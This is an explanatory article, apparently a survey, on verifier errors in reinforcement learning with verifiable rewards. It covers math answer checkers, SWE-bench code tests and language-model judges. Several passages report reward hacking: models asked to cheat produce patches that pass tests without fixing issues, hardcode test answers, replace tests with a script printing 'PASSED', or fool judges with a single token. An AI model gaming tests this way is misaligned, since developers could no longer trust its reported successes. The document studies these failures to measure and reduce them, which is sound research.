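# Verifier errors, noisy rewards and spurious rewards in training with verifiable rewards

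## How training with verifiable rewards works, and what counts as a verifier error

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several responses to a mathematics question or a programming task, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm then makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR on models that have already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

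The method assumes that the check is right, but it is often wrong. Checkers reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form, and they accept programs with bugs that the tests don't trigger. Some models even score higher on mathematics tests after training with random rewards. These findings raise the questions of how a checker's errors affect the model trained with it, and how much of the gain from a meaningful reward comes from teaching the model to be correct rather than bringing out what it could already do.

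### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each partly by chance, so the same question can get different responses each time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four parts: sampling, scoring, normalising and updating.

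Suppose the question is how long a train takes to cover 240 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour, and the reference answer in the training data is "3 hours". The policy writes a group of eight responses, called *rollouts*. Real runs use groups of 16 or 64. Three of the eight responses are correct and five are wrong. The *verifier*, the program or model that assigns the reward, gives 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to each it rejects.

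Next the algorithm turns rewards into *advantages*. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. With three rewards of 1 and five of 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead takes much less memory and computation.

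The update then changes the model's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in a response has the same advantage. If a response takes a wrong turn, recovers and ends correctly, the update therefore reinforces the wrong turn too. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

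Clipping is one of two methods that keep the policy from changing too fast or too far. It removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, for example 20%, from its old value in the direction the advantage favours. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping because repeated updates on the same samples otherwise tended to make destructively large changes to the policy.

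The *KL penalty* is an amount subtracted from the training objective that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developer chooses how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

### Why developers chose rules

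Before RLVR, the standard source of reward was a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human preferences to score responses. Policies tend to produce responses that such a network scores highly but people would not, a failure called reward hacking. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which gave RLVR its name, kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. For about 15,000 mathematics questions, the function extracted the final answer and compared it with the stored one. For about 15,000 other prompts, small programs checked whether the response obeyed an explicit instruction. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward made results worse.

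The approach spread with DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained only with rule-based rewards, which used answer matching for mathematics, a compiler and test cases for code, and a check that the response followed the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, so it needed more than five million verdicts, far more than people could give by hand.

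Rules also looked hard to game, but while no choice of words will make a failing program pass its tests, a program can pass them without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi cite one earlier survey that presented RLVR as all but eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler, and another work that called exact matching unhackable. The early papers were more cautious than these two works. Lambert and colleagues reported that average scores across their evaluations usually fell as they loosened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* lists reward hacking among its limitations and says that success depends on a reliable reward signal.

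### What a wrong verdict does to the update

In the train example, suppose the verifier takes the last number in each response and compares it with 3, a rule much like the one in *Tülu 3* for school mathematics. One of the three correct rollouts ends with "180 minutes", so the verifier compares 180 with 3 and rejects the rollout. One of the five wrong rollouts ends with "3 minutes", and the verifier accepts it.

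Three of the eight rollouts still pass, so the average reward is still 0.375 and the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. A developer watching the reward curve would see no change. But "3 minutes" now has an advantage of +1.29 and the correct "180 minutes" has −0.77, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Across the group, the average advantage is now +0.60 for correct rollouts and −0.36 for wrong ones. The update still favours correct responses overall, but the gap between the two averages is 0.96, less than half the 2.07 it was with a perfect verifier.

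The effect can be larger on hard questions. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, twice what a correct response got in the example, because no other rollout in the group is rewarded.

A wrong response that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A correct response that it rejects is a *false negative*, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. In the example the rates are one in five and one in three. Rad and colleagues combine them in a single number, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

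J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts wrong responses at the same rate as correct ones, so its verdicts give no information about correctness. A coin flip, for example, accepts 50% of each. When J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.47, and the gap in advantages also shrank to 0.47 times its original size. The theory of noisy rewards starts from this relation between J and the gap.

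The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted responses that are wrong also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. If a policy answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 20% of the wrong ones, J is a respectable 0.8, but nearly four in five rewarded responses are wrong.

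### Where errors enter

The stored reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. If it is wrong, the verifier rejects correct responses and accepts responses that match the mistake. For code, a test suite replaces the reference answer, and a missing test is like an incomplete reference answer.

Errors can also occur during extraction, when the program looks for the final answer in the response before comparing it. Developers usually ask the policy to put the answer in a marked box, and a correct response that leaves it outside the box may be graded as incorrect. The error in the train example occurs at this stage, because the rule discards the unit.

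Errors can also arise when the verifier compares answers. Mathematics verifiers mostly use hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal, and no set of rules covers every case, so they can reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. With code, the more familiar error is accepting an incorrect program that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. In some training setups, the policy can also write to the files that hold the tests or the grading program, and so can change the verdict directly.

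Whether a verdict counts as a verifier error depends on the standard of correctness. Most studies call a response correct if its final answer is right. Suppose a rollout divides 240 by 60, gets 4, subtracts 1 for no reason and ends with the correct answer, "3 hours". Accepting it is right by the final-answer standard, but is a false positive if correctness means sound reasoning. Published error rates mostly use the final-answer standard, so a verifier with a reported false-positive rate near zero may still reward a lot of bad reasoning.

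### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rate can affect training differently if one makes random errors and the other makes systematic ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Experimenters produce such errors by flipping a fixed share of verdicts. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some feature of the question or the response, such as a format, a keyword or closeness to the right number.

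The policy cannot influence random errors, so their rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn, so their rates change as the policy changes. The rejection of "180 minutes" is systematic, and the policy can harmlessly avoid it by answering in hours. A false positive instead rewards a wrong answer, so the update makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

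Some systematic false positives are not much easier to produce than correct answers. To get a reward for "3 minutes", the policy still has to work out the 3, which is most of the problem. If a verifier accepted any response containing a certain word, the policy could get the reward much more easily by including that word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether a false positive is exploitable therefore depends partly on the policy, because one that no rollout triggers earns no reward and has no effect on training.

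Errors in real verifiers are mostly systematic. A fixed test suite that misses a bug in a program will miss it every time that program comes up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) experimented with ordinary code tests that accept some incorrect programs. It found that the rewards for buggy programs were concentrated on tasks that could have been predicted, a pattern that an average error rate doesn't show.

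The *verifier reward* is the average reward that the actual verifier gives, and training optimises it. The *oracle reward* is the average reward that a perfect verifier would give. If the verifier has exploitable errors, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. At first it accepts 50% of a policy's responses, and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80% but half of the accepted responses are now wrong, only 40% of all responses are correct, even though the verifier reward has risen.

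Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record cannot be used to tell whether some accepted responses are wrong, however much of it one keeps. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. Detecting these errors requires other evidence, such as a person's audit of a sample of accepted responses or a better verifier.

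### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual test score, *pass@1*, is the share of questions a model gets right with a single response. *pass@k* is the share for which at least one of k responses is correct. The two scores can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one response per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

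To estimate pass@k they drew n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this expression over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For the train question, with three correct rollouts in eight, pass@1 is 37.5% and pass@4 is 93%.

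If training raises the number of correct rollouts from three to six out of eight, pass@1 doubles to 75%, while pass@4 rises only from 93% to 100%. The policy could already solve this question and now does so more reliably, which researchers call *elicitation*. It would be better evidence of a new ability if the policy failed a question in hundreds of tries before training and solved it afterwards. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k is therefore a standard way to study what RLVR adds, though at large k a lucky guess at a short numerical answer also counts as a solution. pass@k also depends on a verifier, and a single false positive among the k responses marks the question as solved.

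## Measured errors of mathematics answer checkers and answer keys

Most verifiers that check mathematics answers use hand-written rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer. Audits have found that these rule-based verifiers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones, and that some reference answers are wrong.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "The answer is 0.5." The checker first extracts the final answer. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used a program that takes the last boxed expression. If there is no box, it takes what follows the words "answer is" or, failing that, the last non-empty line. Here it would extract "0.5." with the full stop. If the response had no box or "answer is" and its last line were "so we get 0.5 and half the tickets are red", the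 program would extract the whole line, which later steps are unlikely to match with 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The checker then normalises both answers by removing differences in formatting that don't affect the meaning. It may delete spaces and the final full stop, or replace one LaTeX command for a fraction with another (LaTeX is the notation in which models and datasets usually write mathematics). Sometimes this step removes too much. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that one checker could lose the exponent when it read a². A checker that did this to both answers would treat a² and a as equal.

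The last step is the comparison, which can take three forms. A text comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, because the characters differ. A numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts the answer if they are close enough, but a simple version can't read fractions such as 1/2. A symbolic comparison passes both expressions to algebra software, which tries to show that they are equal. It can match (1 − p²)/3 with (−p² + 1)/3, but it fails if the software can't read one of the expressions or runs out of time.

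Many checkers start with the comparisons that need little compute and accept an answer at the first match. The Skywork developers compared the answers as text and, if the text didn't match, called Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face. They also had to put the reference answer in a box, because parsing it unboxed could change the expression.

Xin tested different ways of comparing answers on 5,556 responses that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Exact text matching agreed with the labels on 76% of answers that were small numbers, and numerical comparison agreed on 99%. For answers with a unit written out, the figures were 60% and 100%. But numerical comparison could handle only 31% of the responses. The sample was chosen to include cases on which the checkers disagreed, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating ordinary error rates.

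### Error rates on real responses

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training datasets and tested three open-source checkers on the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 examples from the wider study, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Their average false-negative rate, the share of correct answers they rejected, was therefore 7% to 14%. On a fifth dataset, of general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. The table gives the false-negative rate of each checker on each dataset.

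| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The verl checker mostly compares text, while the other two also interpret LaTeX, which probably explains why it rejected more.

High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. If 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 accepts 810 correct responses and about 8 of the 100 wrong ones. It is therefore useful to measure the false-positive rate directly, and the measured rates are also low. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), by Cai and colleagues. In that measurement, a rule-based checker produced 10.4%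 false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, which gives a J of about 0.90.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) collected 750 responses from three models to 250 problems, many chosen because their answers are difficult to check. Three rule-based checkers accepted 0% to 1.6% of the wrong responses but only 10% to 68% of the correct ones. Because of how the problems were chosen, the rates for correct responses are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

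The largest audit, in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined responses that a checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of about 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models then judged these again, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the two models on one.

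The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not a false-negative rate, although the paper's abstract applies it to model-generated responses in general. The model wrote about a million responses. If all those outside the 226,000 were correct and accepted, the 87,000 mistaken rejections would be about 10% of all correct responses, which gives a rough estimate of the false-negative rate. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because some of the other responses had no boxed answer or were wrong. The estimate is close to the results of Huang and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues.

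### Which correct answers checkers reject

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They accept an answer only when a rule shows that it equals the reference, and the rules cover only some of the forms a correct answer can take. Wrong answers rarely equal the reference by accident. Language-model judges don't need a rule for each form, but they accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do.

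Xu and colleagues sorted the mistaken rejections by cause. The most common was ordinary language in one of the answers, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5), came third. Some of their other examples are debatable, such as accepting 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7. A stricter judge would reject some of these answers and arrive at a figure below 38.5%.

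Checkers also reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on two models that reason at length before answering, and was much higher on weaker models. They attribute the gap to difficult questions that only the stronger models solve, whose answers are hard to match with rules. If so, the false-negative rate is likely to rise as a model improves during training, and most of the mistaken rejections will be on the questions it could learn the most from.

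### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

The audits above need a person or a language model to decide which responses are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection of such a rewrite must be an error. The audit applied 43 kinds of change, including some that made the answer wrong, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

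A program that tidies both answers and compares them as text accepted 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. A program that tries text, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when set to look for plain expressions instead of LaTeX. Each percentage covers only the kinds of rewrite that the configuration is meant to handle, so the samples differ in size, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. In a fairer comparison on the same 31,266 pairs, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9%. Without the 2,000 artificial reference answers that Xin wrote to cover rare forms, the range of acceptance rates narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

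Trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures of Math-Verify with its default settings. It accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it. When fractions were rewritten as decimals, or decimals as fractions, the text-based program rejected 25% of the results and Math-Verify's plain-expression setting rejected 19%. The text-based program also rejected 35% of rewritten square roots, while Math-Verify's default settings rejected almost none.

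The program with three comparisons never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but on 12.7% of the rewrites it crashed or gave no verdict. It could not handle sets or unreduced fractions such as 2/4. If a training run gives no reward in such cases, the effect on the policy is the same as that of a rejection.

This program also accepted some wrong answers because its numerical comparison allows a difference of one part in 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. In Xin's test, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when the reference was smaller, for an average false-positive rate of 16%. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

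Testing a checker on rewritten answers shows which forms it wrongly rejects, but not how often a model writes those forms. Math-Verify rejected 5% to 12% of real correct mathematics answers in the audit by Huang and colleagues, compared with 20% of Xin's rewrites under its default settings, though the two studies may have configured the checker differently. This suggests that Xin is wrong to call the error rates measured on rewrites a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real responses. Xin's other study also suggests that the rewrites exaggerate the problem. When Xin scored real groups of eight responses with four rule-based checkers, switching from one checker to another changed the sign of at least one response's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

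### Errors that fall on the same question

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread evenly over questions. If a reference answer is in a form that the checker can't match, the checker may reject every correct rollout in that question's group. For example, if the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and all eight rollouts answer "odd", every reward is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question even though all eight answers were correct.

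Xin tested for such clustering with 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to questions from three mathematics datasets. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. It would be about 0 if errors fell independently and 1 if the verdicts in each group were either all right or all wrong. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective sample size:

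8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

Eight verdicts on one question therefore give about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent verdicts. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. An incomplete run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a higher overall correlation of 0.66.

These figures probably overstate how far the checker's own mistakes cluster. Xin calculated the errors from the verdicts of rule-based checkers, not from the human labels, so the correlation may partly reflect question difficulty, since a model tends to get all its answers to an easy question right and all its answers to a hard one wrong. Xin acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of answer form. The study gives good reason to doubt that errors are independent, but its figure of 0.53 is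 not a reliable estimate of how strongly they are linked.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

A checker that compares answers perfectly will still give wrong verdicts if the answer key, the stored reference answers, is wrong. Most of the audits above can't detect this because they treat the key as correct. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the question. Their precision of 0.99 therefore means that about 99% of accepted answers match the key, though some of those answers may be wrong.

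An incomplete answer key causes only false negatives. If a question asks for a number whose square is 4 and the key contains only 2, the checker rejects −2. A wrong key also causes false positives. Either fault affects every rollout for the question, so the errors are systematic, and better rules for comparing answers can't remove them.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers. Other researchers had built it from answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to DeepScaleR problems and that didn't match the answer key. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these answers and found 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that rule-based checking had missed.

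GPT-5 Pro found that the answer key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset as correct answers that had been marked wrong, either because the key was incomplete or because equivalent answers had not been recognised. The dataset contained only answers that had failed to match the key, and problems with a faulty key are more likely to produce such answers, so neither figure is an error rate for DeepScaleR as a whole. GPT-5 Pro may also have listed some invalid answers as valid. Zhu and Kang accepted that risk because they wanted to keep only answers that were certainly wrong, even if they removed some wrong answers by mistake.

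### What an audit of a fixed sample can miss

Even a careful audit can miss rare false positives. Tao and colleagues' results imply that about 360 of their 750 responses were wrong, and one checker accepted none of these, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%. A large training run needs millions of verdicts, so a checker that wrongly accepted one in a thousand wrong responses could still reward thousands of them.

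The sample also comes from particular models at a particular time, while the policy changes throughout training and may start to write answers in forms the audit never included. Gupta and Joshi conclude that audits of fixed samples may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, though they add that no study has measured this directly during training.

An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. The program that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has a high false-positive rate on answers that are off by one, but a policy has to solve nearly the whole problem to benefit from that error, as with "3 minutes" in the train example.

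## Measured errors of code tests and language-model judges

Developers check code by running tests, because a program has no final answer to compare with a stored one. When neither tests nor answer matching works, they ask another language model to judge the response. Audits have found that some wrong programs pass the tests of real software projects and some correct ones fail. Most language-model judges are biased towards accepting responses.

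### Why tests err in both directions

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 8, 5] and [2, 2]. One program sets the largest number so far to 0, then replaces it with any larger number it reads. It passes both tests, but for [−4, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1. Any finite set of tests leaves most inputs unchecked, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others.

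Adding tests exposes more incorrect programs. Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, the 164 problems on which OpenAI had measured Codex, as part of the EvalPlus project (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). Gupta and Joshi report that the extra tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Longer test suites can also reject correct programs. The survey cites an inspection of programs for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, which found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed a longer suite were actually wrong.

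SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents that work on whole software projects, takes its tasks from open-source code. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature (an issue) and has to write a change to the code (a patch). The hidden tests come from the developers' own fix (the reference patch). Some of them fail on the original code and must pass after the model's patch is applied, while others already pass and must keep passing.

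The developers only needed these tests to check their own patch, so the tests can depend on details missing from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The reference patch added a function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails at the import, before its behavior is tested. In another task, the reference patch fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one.

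### Correct patches that tests reject

Both examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

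Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to be flawed, so 59.4% overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks without checking all 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. The false-negative rate depends on how many correct patches each flawed test rejects, which neither figure measures.

Over-specific tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release history.

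OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. In 141 of these, the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never stated, and in 15 they contradicted the instructions. Only 34 had insufficient tests. Another 247 had faults in the grading setup, such as a script that ran the whole project's tests and ran out of memory. Many of the repairs to these 247 tasks only narrowed the set of tests that ran, so some of the tasks may have given correct verdicts before the repairs.

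### Wrong patches that tests accept

The low count of insufficient tests is partly due to how the reviewers searched. One of their audits compared tests with instructions without running any code, and another examined failed attempts, which can't reveal a wrong patch that passed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to cheat on 100 of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and for 23 of them it produced a wrong patch that passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite queries by a general method but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

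Rajan's main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attacking model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran every passing patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 other inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference patch.

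| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper reported a figure of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi cite almost the same number. Rajan lowered the original figure after finding that, for three tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the real fix.

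These percentages are the share of tasks a deliberate attacker can cheat on, and depend heavily on the attacker. They count tasks rather than wrong patches, so they are not false-positive rates. A patch that differs from the reference only on inputs outside the issue may be a legitimate alternative, so the last column is the safer measure. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

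Wrong patches also pass tests when the model was not asked to cheat. Rajan examined patches that developers had kept as training data because they passed the tests. In the public dataset SWE-smith, 19.4% of 873 patches gave a different result from the reference on an input that the issue described. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned the answers from a table. The same procedure put the rate of wrong fixes at 5.4% in R2E-Gym, and a similar one put it at 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these verdicts, and two model reviews of the SWE-smith patches were consistent with rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

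Other estimates are much higher. *TestJack* (2026) used one agent to write new tests for patches that had passed a benchmark, and a second agent to check whether the task's instructions required the behavior each test was testing for. Rajan reports that this method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, including 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. Rajan's own check of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

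The two studies examined different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counts as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or 40%, gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two screening models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review kept 12. Rajan calls the result a lower bound. The share of accepted patches that are wrong could therefore range from about 1% to more than 40%, depending on which departures from the reference count as errors.

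Agents can also bypass the tests. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, Dan and colleagues got full marks with a scripted agent that replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Training environments have similar flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run. One coding environment had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left reference solutions where the policy could read them.

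### Tests written by language models

Having a language model write stronger tests can replace false positives in the reward with false negatives. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the wrong patches from the attack, and ran each new test on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The mistakes in the tests included importing code from the wrong place and expecting the opposite of the documented behavior.

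A judging model was little help in identifying which new tests blocked the incorrect patches they targeted. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 31 of those were right. In one run, it classified seven tasks as repaired when only one was. The experiment was small, with eight hackable tasks, and newer models may write better tests than Sonnet 4. But *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which Rajan cites, also found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

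The dependable way to check a new test is to run it on one patch known to be right and one known to be wrong. Using this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

### How often judging models err

Developers use language models as judges partly because rule-based verifiers reject too many correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers raised recall on the Skywork-OR1 mathematics dataset from 84% to 92%, which halves the false-negative rate.

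Language-model verifiers usually produce more false positives than rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers. The language model's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was therefore 0.50, compared with about 0.90 for the rules.

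Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock phrases that introduce a solution. Gupta and Joshi give the average false-positive rates on these inputs as 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These rates matter little while the policy writes ordinary solutions, but a policy that starts producing such inputs in training can be rewarded for them.

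Some judging models err mostly by rejecting correct answers. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured the errors of three reward models, using a threshold to turn their scores into verdicts. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table compares the three models with the verifier from Cai and colleagues' study.

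| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming (APPS) | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the reward models' error rates on correct answers, half of which they had corrupted by changing numbers in the mathematics and adding bugs to the code. A changed number can make a solution visibly contradict itself, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistake. AceMath-7B-RM could therefore accept wrong answers more often in training than the measured 2.0%.

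### Stronger models make mistakes that judges miss

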